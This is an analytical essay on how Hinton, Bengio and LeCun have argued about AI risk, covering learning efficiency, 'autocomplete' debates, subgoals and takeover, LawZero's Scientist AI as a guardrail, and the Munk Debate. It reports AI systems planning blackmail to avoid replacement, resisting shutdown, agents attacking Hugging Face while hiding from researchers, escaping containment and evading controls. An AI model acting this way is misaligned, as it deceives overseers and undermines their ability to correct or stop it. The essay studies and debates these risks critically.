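Hinton's other comparison concerns the learning method. He said the largest chatbots of 2023 had about a trillion connections and the brain has about 100 trillion, yet a chatbot knows far more than a person. In CBS News' *The risks and promise of artificial intelligence*, he concluded that the chatbot has "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections". If a chatbot knows a thousand times as much as a person with a hundredth of the connections, it holds 100,000 times as much per connection.

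Nobody has measured this. "A thousand times as much" is Hinton's impression of how many facts chatbots can produce, and a brain's connections also store how to walk, catch a ball and recognise a friend from behind. Counting weights and brain connections as equal units is only a rough guide, because a connection between living cells has a complicated and changing chemistry that a weight lacks.

The bigger difficulty is that the chatbot has read far more than any person. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), a paper on small language models, reports that Meta's Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, while a 13-year-old may have encountered about 100 million words. The paper calls this a gap of three to four orders of magnitude, but its figures give a ratio of about 150,000 to one, which is more than five. *Bridging the data gap between children and large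 language models* (Frank, 2023) estimates the gap at four or five orders of magnitude. In his essay *The sample efficiency black hole*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that newer leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, while a person hears and sees about 200 million by adulthood.

If one student knew a thousand times more than another after reading 150,000 times as much, few teachers would call the first a better learner.

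Hinton has since offered a similar explanation. He told Mounk that the largest models have about a trillion connections and trillions of examples to learn from, so they must fit a lot of knowledge into relatively few connections. People have the opposite problem, since a brain has 100 trillion connections and two billion seconds of life, or 50,000 connections for every second of experience. He said that backpropagation is very good at solving the first problem and that the brain may use a different method that suits the second. He thought such a method might let AI learn faster. In 2023 he had told PBS he was convinced that the brain's learning algorithm was not as good. By late 2025 he was making the weaker but more defensible claim that the two were "solving somewhat different problems".

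*On the efficiency of human intelligence* (2023) also questions whether a three-year-old's training data is really smaller than a language model's. Besides language, a child takes in a great deal of raw data through sight, hearing and touch, but much of it is repetitive, since one second of looking at a kitchen is very like the next. People who are blind from birth miss most of the visual data, yet grow up just as intelligent. Frank's possible explanations include learning through several senses, but also the concepts children have before they learn to talk and the responses they get from adults.

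*Baby Scale* (2026) trained models only on words that children encounter, using transcripts of videos recorded around children aged 6 to 36 months. With more of this data, the models improved acceptably on tests of grammar, but they improved less than models trained on artificial text on tests of word meanings and knowledge of the world. Results also varied a lot from one child's data to another's. The comparison with children is unequal because the models had only the transcripts and couldn't see the kitchen, the toys or a parent pointing at them, but the experiment gives little support to the idea that current training methods learn better than a brain from the same words.

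Hinton argues that a shortage of text need not hold back AI, because systems can produce their own data. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself. One network judged positions and another suggested moves, and the program then explored where those moves led. When a move that had looked good kept leading to defeat, training adjusted the networks to rate it lower. Hinton thinks language models could improve in a similar way by using reasoning to find contradictions in their beliefs, and that mathematics is a natural place to do this. Chess and mathematics have rules that determine whether an answer is right. In medicine or politics, a model's beliefs may be consistent but false, and only outside evidence would correct them.

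The brain uses far less energy than digital AI. It runs on about 20 watts, so two billion seconds of life take roughly 11,000 kilowatt-hours, about what an American home uses in a year. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, write that brains learn and adapt over a lifetime on "orders of magnitude less energy" than modern AI. *Mortal Computation* (2023), which takes up Hinton's term, presents this saving as the main reason to give up immortal software. Hinton accepts that the brain is more efficient, and he includes high energy use in his definition of the digital path. High energy use limits how many copies of a model a company can afford to run, but not how capable they can become if someone is willing to pay.

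### "It is just autocomplete"

Hinton said on PBS that doing autocomplete really well requires understanding what someone is saying. He was responding to Sreenivasan, who had described chatbots as a kind of autocomplete, and he agreed that they were, "in a sense". Many critics would likewise say that it is a mistake to credit a chatbot with knowledge, because it only predicts the next word.

Hinton gave Mounk a fuller version. A simple program could use a table of common phrases to guess that "chips" will follow "fish and", without understanding anything. But when the text is a question and the next word begins the answer, no table could cover every possible question, so a system that predicts well must have learned something about what questions mean. On this view, training a network to predict words forces it to understand them.

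Hinton also believes that people and chatbots understand sentences in the same way. A language model turns each word into a large set of active features. "Cat" might activate features for being alive, hairy and domestic. "May" could be a month, a woman's name or a verb like "might", so its features are uncertain at first. The features of nearby words then affect one another until they fit together. He illustrated this on One Decision with an invented verb in the sentence "She scrummed him with the frying pan." Listeners guess at once that she hit him, because the other words suggest that meaning.

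His opponents include the linguists Noam Chomsky and Emily Bender. Bender helped to coin the phrase "stochastic parrots" for language models in a 2021 paper with Timnit Gebru and others. Hinton tends to treat Chomsky and Bender as one camp. He told Mounk that people who talk about stochastic parrots mostly follow Chomsky in thinking that language is innate, and he said that chatbots refute this by learning grammar without innate knowledge of it. But a chatbot needs 150,000 times as much text as a child, so its success is weak evidence about whether children have such knowledge. Bender's argument, which does not rely on innate grammar, is that meaning depends on a link between words and something outside language, such as an object or a speaker's intention, and that a system trained only on text never gets that link. LeCun has a related objection, that language models lack a world model. Hinton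 gave a partial answer in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, where he said that a machine could in principle think without any experience of sensing or moving, but that such experience makes it much easier to build an intelligent one.

Research since then partly supports each side. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, traced how one of its models named the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced those features with ones for California, it answered "Sacramento", which a table of phrases would not do. The same year, researchers at Harvard and MIT trained a network that accurately predicted the paths of planets. When they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity.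 Good prediction can evidently come from understanding or from shortcuts that happen to work on the examples at hand, so Hinton's word "forces" is too strong.

Whether AI systems really understand may not matter much for the danger. Chess programs came to beat every human player without anyone first deciding whether they understood chess. Hinton uses words like "thought" in a similarly practical way. He told PBS that a chatbot that kept bringing up Beyoncé evidently thought he was a teenage girl, meaning that attributing this belief to it explained its answers and predicted what it would say if he asked. A system that thinks only in that sense could still pursue a goal very effectively.

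### From smarter to dangerous

Hinton's explanation of how a knowledgeable AI could become a threat depends on subgoals, because knowledge alone does not lead to action. He told the May 2023 conference that evolution gave people built-in motives, such as finding food and staying alive, which AI does not have. But an AI could acquire similar aims as steps towards whatever goal it has. He stressed gaining control in his first interviews. Survival is another such aim, since a system that has been switched off cannot finish its task. AI researchers call this idea instrumental convergence, and it is older than Hinton's warnings.

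His NewsHour example of finding a taxi to the airport helps show a weakness in this argument. Owning a taxi company would also help, but travellers just pay for a ride. Seizing control takes time and invites resistance, so for most jobs it would be a bad plan even for a system with no scruples. The argument is stronger for goals that are never finished, and for systems so capable that they could take control easily. Hinton has the second case in mind. In September 2026 he told The Atlantic that an AI much smarter than people will often "just take control away from us because that's the way to get stuff done", as reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026).

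In the same interview, Hinton gave an example of how this could become lethal. If someone told an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, a moderately intelligent system would conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. But Hinton said a "really smart" one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide to have a better world to live in, and that getting rid of them probably wasn't what they intended.

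This is a considerable concession, because it means the mistake in the example would become less likely as AI improved, at least if the system acted on what people meant. The system in the example would have to be capable of carrying out the plan but unable to understand the request. Hinton's reply to the autocomplete objection also makes the mistake seem less likely, because he argues that predicting text has already taught chatbots to understand what people are saying. A system that could explain his jokes should be able to see what is wrong with meeting a climate target by killing everyone.

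Hinton answers that an AI can understand what people want without caring about it. He said a more intelligent AI might be safer if its main concern were human well-being, but that at present "their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them". His argument therefore depends on how developers give a system its goals, and he thinks they have poor control over that. On One Decision he compared the process to raising a child, since programmers write the code for learning but not what the system learns. He complained that current chatbots train on everything on the web, "including the diaries of serial killers". His later safety proposals are mostly attempts to make AI care about people. Critics can reply that developers already train models to refuse harmful requests, with some success. Hinton would need to show that this training fails when a system becomes very capable, and nobody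 can yet test that directly.

A system with bad motives would still need a way to act on them. Hinton usually answers, as he did on CNN, that it would persuade people. He told 60 Minutes that AI would learn to do this from novels and "all the books by Machiavelli" (quoted in Fortune, 2024), and he said on One Decision that Donald Trump "managed to invade the Capitol without ever going there". But that crowd already trusted Trump and had followed him for years. Persuading a suspicious engineer to break a safety rule is a different task, and a company could require several people to agree before anyone lifted a restriction.

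One Decision's presenter asked why people couldn't turn the AI off at the wall. Hinton called this "the obvious sensible question" and answered that the AI would persuade whoever was in charge of the switch that turning it off would have terrible consequences. He added that it might interfere with the switch, since by then it could be allocating work to data centres. The second reply depends on people having already given it that job. Both replies rest on the belief he had stated on CNN that less intelligent things very rarely control more intelligent ones. But nearly all the precedents are animals and people, whose drives come from evolution and whom no one designed to accept control.

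Tests and incidents since 2025 have made the subgoal argument less hypothetical. Hinton often cites an experiment in which an AI learned from emails that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair, and then planned to blackmail him. Anthropic ran this test on its own model, using an invented company and engineer, and left the model few options besides blackmail or accepting its replacement. The test shows that a model can reason from having a goal to needing to survive, but like most of the experiments that Uuk and colleagues reviewed, it does not show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

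In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, worked together to attack Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. This was not a staged test of the kind described above. According to Ma, Hinton said that the agents had been instructed to find out how to exploit a software flaw, and that they worked out how to collaborate and hid what they were doing from the researchers. In September OpenAI disclosed further hacks, some of which took place after it had added safeguards. In the July case, hacking was close to what the agents had been asked to do, and nothing in Hinton's account suggests that they wanted power or survival for their own sake. But nobody had told them to deceive the people in charge, and doing so is the sort of subgoal Hinton had been warning about since 2023.

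## Bengio's broadcast warnings from May 2023

Bengio changed his mind gradually, over the winter and spring of 2023. For almost a decade he had been trying to give neural networks system 2 abilities, or slow, deliberate reasoning. At first he took ChatGPT's mistakes as a sign that machines were still far from reasoning this way. He saw clear progress in GPT-4, although he suspected that its designers had changed nothing fundamental and had mainly used more computing power, longer training or better data. He had also spent over two years on his own method, which might provide the abilities that were still missing.

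Bengio reasoned that human-level AI could hardly be centuries away if the same design improved that much when developers made it bigger, and if the missing piece might already be in his laboratory. Counting from August 2023, his new estimate of 5 to 20 years means 2028 to 2043, with a one in ten chance of an earlier or later date. The estimate was a personal judgement, and he wrote that no mathematical model could settle the wider debate. It covered only timing, and his fear came from a separate conclusion. After reading about AI safety, he had decided that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

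Canadian broadcasters were among the first to interview Bengio about AI's risks. On 8 May he appeared on the CBC podcast *Front Burner*, in the episode *AI 'godfather' on the tech's global threat* (2023), which introduced him as a supporter of a pause in developing systems like GPT-4. That spring Vassy Kapelos of CTV's *Question Period* asked him whether AI that matched human intelligence would put humanity at risk. He answered "yes", according to CTV News' *Humanity at risk*, then talked mostly about chatbots that could pass as people and spread disinformation. He wanted severe punishment for this, because "counterfeiting humans should be as bad as counterfeiting money". Hinton made much the same comparison on PBS that May.

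Unlike Hinton, Bengio had signed the pause letter. According to a WNYC Studios transcript, he explained on *The New Yorker Radio Hour* that the signatories wanted to stop only the most powerful systems, not all AI research. He saw a "non-negligible risk" that AI would disrupt democracies in the short term, and thought people could lose control of it in the coming years.

### "You could say I feel lost"

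On 31 May 2023 the BBC published an interview headlined *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio feels 'lost' over life's work*, which quoted him as saying, "You could say I feel lost. But you have to keep going." The BBC used the word "regretted" only of Hinton, but other outlets applied it to Bengio. Pringle wrote in a headline the same day that Bengio "has regrets over his life's work", and Landymore used the stronger headline *Man Who Helped Invent Modern AI Is Now Wracked With Regret*.

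In August Bengio wrote that the headline was "a statement I never made", to the BBC or anyone else. By his account, he had told the BBC that it was emotionally challenging for people inside the field, especially if, like him, "you've built your career, your identity" around bringing something useful and good to society. He meant that he was reconsidering whether the direction of his work still fitted his values.

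News Sniffer, a website that tracks edits to news stories, recorded nine changes to the BBC article. The first version already had the disputed headline and quotation, including the word "lost". Within 32 minutes, editors had moved LeCun's view that apocalyptic warnings were overblown higher up, next to the paragraph on Hinton. Editors later added a passage about "bad actors", a line saying that Bengio's concerns were "taking a personal toll", and a video in which, according to its caption, he likened his emotions to those of the atom bomb's inventors. The headline and quotation were still unchanged in the eighth version, which came 14 days after the seventh.

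Both accounts include the remark about the emotional challenge, but the BBC cut it short and followed it with "You could say I feel lost", which Bengio's account leaves out. Bengio may have been objecting to the headline, since the quotation does not connect "lost" with his life's work. "You could say" also sounds as if he was accepting a word the interviewer had suggested. Or the BBC may have misquoted him. Only a recording of the whole interview could settle this.

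Bengio's comments to CTV that spring support his version. He said he had built his "whole career and motivation" on the idea of doing good, and that shifting his views had been difficult. He was clearly troubled, but he doesn't disown his research in either version. His later language was harsher. In an open letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he wrote that for a long time he "couldn't face the fact" that his life's work could do harm.

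### The extinction statement

The BBC interview came out the day after the Center for AI Safety released the one-sentence statement on extinction. Bengio was the second signatory listed, after Hinton. Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who headed three leading AI companies, also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also named Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, and noted that no leader from Meta had signed. It counted three Turing Award winners: Hinton, Bengio and the cryptographer Martin Hellman. The Center's published list of signatories includes a fourth, Joseph Sifakis, along with Bill Gates, the congressman Ted Lieu and the climate writer Bill McKibben.

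The sentence contains no probability, date or cause and recommends no particular measure. The organisers kept it short because they thought people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. People who put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent could sign it alongside people who put it at 50 per cent. The signatures are good evidence that many experts thought the risk deserved serious attention, but they don't show how likely those experts thought extinction was.

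In the BBC interview Bengio talked mainly about the misuse of AI by the military, terrorists or "somebody very angry, psychotic". He added that systems smarter than people would be hard to stop. He said governments should register and audit AI companies, as they do makers of aircraft and medicines, and that people who work closely with these systems should have ethical training and certification. Three weeks later, on 22 June, he debated LeCun and others at the Munk Debate on whether AI is an existential threat. The Hub previewed the debate with interviews.

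### From chatbots to agents

By 2025 Bengio's main subject was agents. That January in Davos, CNBC recorded an episode of its podcast *Beyond the Valley* with him and Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. Both said that developers could lose control of AGI if they built it as an agent, according to Newsio's *'Dangerous proposition'* (2025). CNBC's running order (2025) has almost nine minutes on the concerns and under six on the solution. In June he told James Copnall of the BBC World Service, in *Yoshua Bengio: AI's risks must be acknowledged* (2025), that models that mimic human behaviour with all its flaws carried risks.

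Some broadcasters gave him a lot of airtime. The BBC's *Stephen Fry Meets Godfather of AI* (2025), in which he and the actor discussed their shared worries, was scheduled nine times between 8 November and 28 December. ABC's *Yoshua Bengio Explains Why AI Could Become a Threat to Humanity* (2025) is a 29-minute interview by Sarah Ferguson, which the Australian current-affairs programme *7.30* published on 18 December. At Davos the next month he spoke to Business Today (2026), which summed up his view of AI as a vehicle with "no steering". He also spoke there to the podcast *Radio Davos*, in an interview that Pomeroy and Whiting (2026) edited for the World Economic Forum.

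The format affected how much Bengio could explain. Bloomberg's *AI Scientist Bengio* (2026), from 4 June, fitted 12 questions into 11 minutes, starting with "Is AI safe?" Ten days later, on the Italian broadcaster Rai's *In Mezz'ora*, he spoke for almost seven minutes before the second question, which began, "Professor, you've really scared us."

In September 2026, while OpenAI's rogue agents were in the news, Bengio told the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI and needed guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls (RTL Today, 2026, *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP*). Three days later, a headline quoted him as saying it was time to "se réveiller" ("wake up") (Van Dyk, 2026, *Un des pionniers de l'IA dit qu'il est temps de «se réveiller»*). On 20 September, he appeared on the Quebec talk show *Tout le monde en parle*. The host mentioned a former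 Anthropic employee who had said that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade, and asked whether this was the "IA-pocalypse". Bengio hesitated and said, "Peut-être" ("Maybe") (Lepage-Boily, 2026, *Un invité de «Tout le monde en parle» tient un discours inquiétant*).

| Date | Programme | Danger he stressed | Remedy he proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | *Question Period*, CTV News | Chatbots posing as people and spreading disinformation | Severe punishment for passing AI off as human |
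| 31 May 2023 | Interview, BBC | Misuse by armies, terrorists or disturbed individuals | Registration and audits of companies, certified staff |
| 2023 | *The New Yorker Radio Hour*, WNYC Studios | Disruption of democracy, then loss of control | A pause for the most powerful systems |
| 16 June 2025 | *The Interview*, BBC World Service | Models that deceive and blackmail to preserve themselves | AI that understands people without copying them |
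| January 2026 | *Radio Davos*, Pomeroy and Whiting | AI that behaves badly for reasons its makers cannot see | AI with no hidden agenda |
| 14 June 2026 | *In Mezz'ora*, Rai | Loss of control, dictatorship, engineered pandemics | Public awareness, European investment in AI |
| 20 September 2026 | *Tout le monde en parle*, Lepage-Boily | Groups of AIs that lie and break the law, new viruses | More attention and better understanding |

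In 2023 Bengio proposed rules that a government could have written into law. By June 2026 he was telling Rai that he wished he had a "magic formula", and he said governments would act once enough of the public understood the risks, as they had at the start of the pandemic. His technical proposals had become more detailed by then, but they are hard to explain on a talk show. Two months after *Tout le monde en parle*, a CBS News interview still carried the headline "We're racing towards huge dangers".

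### Goals that nobody can check

The danger Bengio now stresses most is a capable agent whose goals nobody can verify. Developers reward behaviour they like and hope that the right goal develops, rather than writing goals into the agent. If a company rewards a customer-service agent whenever customers report that it has solved their problem, an agent that aims to solve problems will earn the reward, but so will one that aims to get good reports by any means. The two behave the same way until the second meets a customer who is easier to mislead than to help. Tests before release may not reveal the difference, especially if the agent can recognise a test. On *Radio Davos*, in an episode whose transcript the World Economic Forum published, Bengio compared the process to raising a baby tiger, which may or may not grow up friendly.

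Bengio thinks the evidence for this is growing. In the abstract for a conference talk, *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, he wrote that deception and self-preservation turn up more often as AI gets better at reasoning and planning, which is what his argument predicts. But part of the increase may reflect greater ability and closer scrutiny, since a weak model could not have carried out such a scheme even if it had the motive, and researchers have been looking much harder for this behaviour.

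The incidents of 2026 are harder to attribute to test design. In a blog post of 11 September, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio wrote that agents had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated "toward goals nobody had specified", such as launching cyberattacks. The last claim may go too far for the Hugging Face incident, where hacking was close to the agents' task. Their attempts to hide what they were doing fit Bengio's description better.

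People could misuse an AI even if it had no bad goals. Bengio wrote in 2023 that someone could turn a harmless-looking model into a malicious one by training it further, with very little data and at almost no cost. He was also struck by AutoGPT, a program that turned a chatbot into an agent that could act on the internet. A company that released a safe model could therefore lose all control over what others turned it into.

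Bengio's worry about concentrated power applies even to an AI that always obeys. He asked Rai's viewers to imagine Hitler or Stalin with today's AI. A dictator would want a system that followed orders reliably, so better methods of control could make this danger worse. That may be why Bengio talks about democracy so much more than Hinton does, and why he has never treated the problem as purely technical. On the podcast Obsolete, he rejected the choice between AI ethics and AI safety as false, and argued that a loss of control would be worth worrying about even if it did not threaten everyone's existence.

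Bengio does not claim to know how likely any of this is. To argue for acting anyway, he cites a disagreement between two physicists in 1939. Enrico Fermi thought there was perhaps a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear chain reaction and considered it conservative to play down the possibility, while Leo Szilard thought it conservative to assume one would happen and take precautions. Bengio argues that scientists should not claim more than the evidence supports, but that people making decisions can't always wait for that evidence. In 2023 he told TIME that perhaps nobody could bring the risks to zero, but that making a bad outcome ten times less likely would be worthwhile.

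That is persuasive if the measure requires little sacrifice. Cutting a 10 per cent risk tenfold removes nine percentage points, but cutting a 1 per cent risk tenfold removes only 0.9. A measure that requires a large sacrifice, such as a long halt to useful research, might therefore be worth it in the first case and not in the second. Bengio can avoid claiming certainty, but he still needs a rough estimate of the risk. The Szilard story is also more convincing in hindsight, because the chain reaction turned out to be possible.

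Bengio accepts Hinton's argument that digital systems have advantages over brains, and both men expect an AI to resist being turned off. Hinton thinks almost any goal could lead an AI to seek control, because control helps to achieve it. But Bengio puts more of the blame on training, which gives AI systems goals that their makers did not choose and cannot see. If training is the source, it might be possible to build a very intelligent system without such goals, and by 2026 Bengio was saying that he knew roughly how to do it.

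Hinton and Bengio also sound very different. Hinton jokes and can seem almost detached, as when he called humanity a possible passing phase. Bengio is earnest and talks about his family. He wrote in 2023 that his grandson, then 20 months old, was very present in his thoughts, and he has examined his own motives at length. He warned people on both sides against overconfidence, including anyone "expressing certainty of upcoming doom". The two have given different advice to people inside the AI companies. In May 2023 Hinton hoped the engineers building these systems would experiment until they learned to control them, while in October 2026 Bengio asked employees who put safety first to leave.

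### LawZero and the "Scientist AI"

Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* put its starting funds at $40 million. Fortune reported $30 million, and the two figures agree if Be Giant, a Canadian publication, was using Canadian dollars. By September 2026 the governments of Canada and Germany had provided another C$300 million, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). LawZero's main project is what Bengio calls a Scientist AI, which would predict and explain but have no goals of its own.

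Bengio thinks that training a chatbot to imitate human writing can teach it human failings, and that training it on people's ratings can teach it to please them. A Scientist AI would instead look for explanations of what it observes and estimate how likely each one is. Suppose the web contains a thousand pages claiming that a certain diet cures cancer. A system that imitates text learns to produce more pages like them. A Scientist AI would try to explain why the pages exist, and might conclude that the people who wrote them were selling the diet. If a user asked whether the diet worked, it would give a low probability, even if the user wanted a different answer.

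Goldman (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*, reported that Bengio wants to use a Scientist AI for scientific research, as a foundation for other systems and as an independent check on agents. He had described the last use in a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*. The Scientist AI could estimate the chance that each action an agent proposed would cause serious harm, and ordinary software could block any action above a set limit. The limit would have to be very strict, because an agent that took 1,000 actions a day, each with a one in 10,000 risk, would have about a 10 per cent chance of causing serious harm each day.

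In April 2026 Bengio discussed the main doubts about the plan with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Critics think it may be less sound in practice than in theory, and that it may come too late because the most advanced AI is improving quickly and is expensive to match. A Scientist AI that fell far behind the agents would also be easy to fool, because a guardrail has to understand an agent's plan well enough to notice hidden harm. To prevent this, LawZero would have to keep up with the leading AI companies, even though it hopes to avoid their race.

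It may also be difficult to keep goals out of such a system. Someone could ask a Scientist AI which sequence of actions was most likely to bring down a power grid, and then have a simple program carry out the answer. The Scientist AI would have no goals of its own, but together with the program it would work as an agent. Bengio recognises that people could misuse a Scientist AI, and he told Goldman that LawZero's board would help to stop it becoming "a tool of domination". Maria Eitel, founder of the Nike Foundation, chairs the board, which includes the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The board can decide whom LawZero works with, but it cannot stop others from copying a published method.

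Companies may not want a Scientist AI. Bengio has said that they can "make the fast buck" with agents, and that the pressure to automate work is "irresistible". A separate guardrail might suit them better than an AI that never acts, because they could keep selling agents.

Bengio told Goldman in January 2026 that his optimism had grown "by a big margin", and that he was "very confident" it was possible to build AI without hidden goals. He admitted that few others working on catastrophic risk agreed. Eight months later he was saying that humanity was losing control. The two statements are compatible, because the first was about whether a solution exists and the second was about what companies were doing in the meantime. But a viewer who heard only one would get a very different idea of his outlook depending on which it was.

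### Speaking for himself and for the report

Bengio has also chaired the International AI Safety Report since it began. Governments agreed to commission it at their first AI safety summit, in England in November 2023. Its experts review the evidence without recommending particular policies. The 2026 edition covers loss of control, deepfakes, job losses, cyberattacks and biological weapons, as well as the problem that models increasingly detect when researchers are testing them. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio: 'The ball is in policymakers' hands'*, he said that efforts to reduce the risks were lagging behind.

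Chairing the report has probably made Bengio's interviews more concrete, because he has to keep up with the research. In 2023 he mostly described what might happen, but on Rai he cited experiments in which AI systems resisted being shut down, and an AI at the Chinese company Alibaba that got around its controls to reach the company's network.

Chairing the report does not seem to have made him more cautious on air. The report describes wide disagreement among experts about how likely a loss of control is, but he told AFP that it was already under way. He also told Rai that the effects of AI could be much greater than most governments, journalists "and even AI scientists" predict, a view outside the consensus that his own report tries to describe. Viewers could easily miss the difference between his campaigning and his role as chair. The BBC World Service and Rai both billed him as a founder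 of the field and a Turing Award winner, and neither programme description mentioned the report.

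## LeCun's rebuttals from June 2023

Two weeks after the BBC published its interview with Bengio, LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, told BBC News that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous", according to Citi Newsroom. He was in Paris on 13 June 2023 for an event at which Meta showed reporters its latest research. Other researchers, including Andrew Ng, have also doubted the warnings on television, but LeCun is the only one of these doubters who is also known as a "godfather" of AI.

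### "Preposterously ridiculous"

LeCun said there was "no question" that machines would outsmart people, though not for many years. He called the idea of a takeover "a projection of human nature on machines". He said people could always shut down the data centre that an advanced AI depended on, and if a design turned out to be unsafe, "you just don't build it". Taylor (2023) reported these remarks in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, alongside a survey from the same week. In it, 42 per cent of 119 chief executives at a Yale meeting said AI had the potential to destroy humanity within five to ten years.

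Reporters gave different accounts of what LeCun found preposterous. Kahn (2023), who attended the event, applied the word in *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'* to one scenario, in which people accidentally create a superintelligent AI and it escapes before anyone realises. Digital Trends applied it to any superintelligent AI escaping control, and Taylor to the whole idea of a grave threat. Someone could reject the sudden accident and still worry about a slow loss of control, or about misuse. But Taylor's account, the broadest, fits what LeCun said later. When the Wall Street Journal asked him in 2024 whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity, he called that "complete B.S.", TechSpot reported.

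### The Munk Debate

On 22 June LeCun faced Bengio in Toronto at the Munk Debates, a Canadian series in which the audience votes before and after each debate. The motion was "AI research and development poses an existential threat" (Munk Debates, *Artificial Intelligence Debate*, 2023). Bengio and Tegmark argued for it, against LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute. Each speaker had six minutes to open and a short rebuttal, and then the four argued freely for about 40 minutes. The organisers put a video online.

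LeCun and Mitchell voted the same way but agreed on little else. LeCun thought superhuman AI was possible but that people would keep it under control. Mitchell did not expect AI to match people in the foreseeable future and thought that talk of extinction could itself do harm. In an interview with The Hub before the debate, she disputed a popular story that GPT-4 had hired a human worker and lied to get past an online test for robots. She had found that a person typed in every step and suggested using a hiring service, and that the model could not access the web.

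According to von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, LeCun compared the risk of extinction from AI to the risk from an asteroid, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. Von Wendt, who openly favoured the motion, at first reported that Bengio gave a 10 to 50 per cent chance of catastrophe. Bengio wrote in to clarify that the figure was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands at a workshop.

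Before the debate, 67 per cent of the audience supported the motion and 33 per cent opposed it, and about 92 per cent said they were prepared to change their minds. The voting system broke down at the end of the evening, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. They first showed a result of 61 to 39, but their final tally was 64 to 36, a three-point swing against the motion that made LeCun and Mitchell the winners.

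Munk Debates (2023) later announced that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions, but that was the net swing, which would be the same if 20 percent had moved one way and 17 percent the other. It is unclear how many people answered the email. If 500 did, chance could have shifted the result by about four points in either direction, which is more than the swing. LeCun and Mitchell won under the rules, but nearly two-thirds of those who voted still thought AI was an existential threat.

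### From Meta to AMI Labs

In a long television interview that CBS broadcast in late 2023, LeCun warned of a different danger, a future in which a few AI systems supply nearly everything people read and learn. He told CBS News that those systems should not be "controlled by a small number of companies on the West Coast". His proposed solution was open AI models, which anyone can download and change. In March 2024, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he called this concentration of power "a much bigger danger than everything else".

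Bengio also fears concentrated power, but he worries that anyone who can download a model can retrain it to do harm. LeCun accepts that risk. In a print interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he compared AI to the printing press, whose benefits were so large that "you might want to live with those risks". The two men disagree partly about values, specifically how much danger people should accept in return for freedom and progress. But LeCun admitted that there is no trade-off for someone who thinks everyone could die. He called that belief "a big jump to make", so they also disagree about the facts.

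*The rise of Yann LeCun* (Smith, 2025) reported in November 2025 that LeCun was planning to leave Meta to launch a start-up. He is now executive chairman of that company, AMI Labs, which is trying to build AI around world models. At a conference in July 2026, he explained why he thought large language models were a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

LeCun remained as critical of the warnings after leaving Meta. In May 2026 he told Axios that they were "extremely destructive" as well as wrong, and that some high-school students were depressed because they had read that AI would cause human extinction (Axios, *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, 2026). That October he told Fortune in a print interview that he was not worried "at all" about extinction, and he called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "completely deluded" (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann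 LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). Less than two weeks later he told reporters in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction.

### What language models lack

LeCun's forecasts are closer to Bengio's than the word "preposterous" suggests. He has said that human-level AI could arrive in 5 to 10 years, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*. In 2023, Bengio estimated 5 to 20 years. But LeCun denies that language models will reach human level. In his view, they lack lasting memory, reasoning, planning and an understanding of the physical world.

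LeCun argued that a language model predicts one word, adds it to the text and predicts the next, and that nothing in this procedure requires it to work out where an action will lead before taking it. In talks around 2023 he also argued that errors build up. If each word has a 1 per cent chance of sending an answer off course, and nothing brings it back, a 100-word answer has about a 37 per cent chance of staying on course (0.99¹⁰⁰), and a 1,000-word answer has almost no chance.

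He wants to replace this with a system that learns how the world behaves. Meta released an early step toward it, called I-JEPA, on the day he spoke in Paris. During training, the software hides large blocks of an image and predicts an abstract description of what is missing rather than the individual pixels. If the hidden block contains the back half of a dog, the system should predict hind legs and a tail and ignore the position of each hair. A system that could do the same for video might predict what will happen when someone pushes a glass off a table. People know this without having read about it, and LeCun thinks most human knowledge is like this. He pointed out that AI could pass the American bar exam in 2023 but could not load a dishwasher, which a ten-year-old can learn to do in ten minutes.

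LeCun also thinks this weakness makes language models unsafe. In an April 2026 lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he said it is "a very bad way to produce an action" if a system cannot predict the consequences. He had gone further before the Munk Debate, when he called systems like ChatGPT "intrinsically unsafe". He did not believe that simply making them bigger could produce human-level intelligence, but he thought the result would be unsafe too if it did. His view on this point is close to Bengio's. LeCun's reassurance depends on his forecast that developers will abandon language models before the models become too capable.

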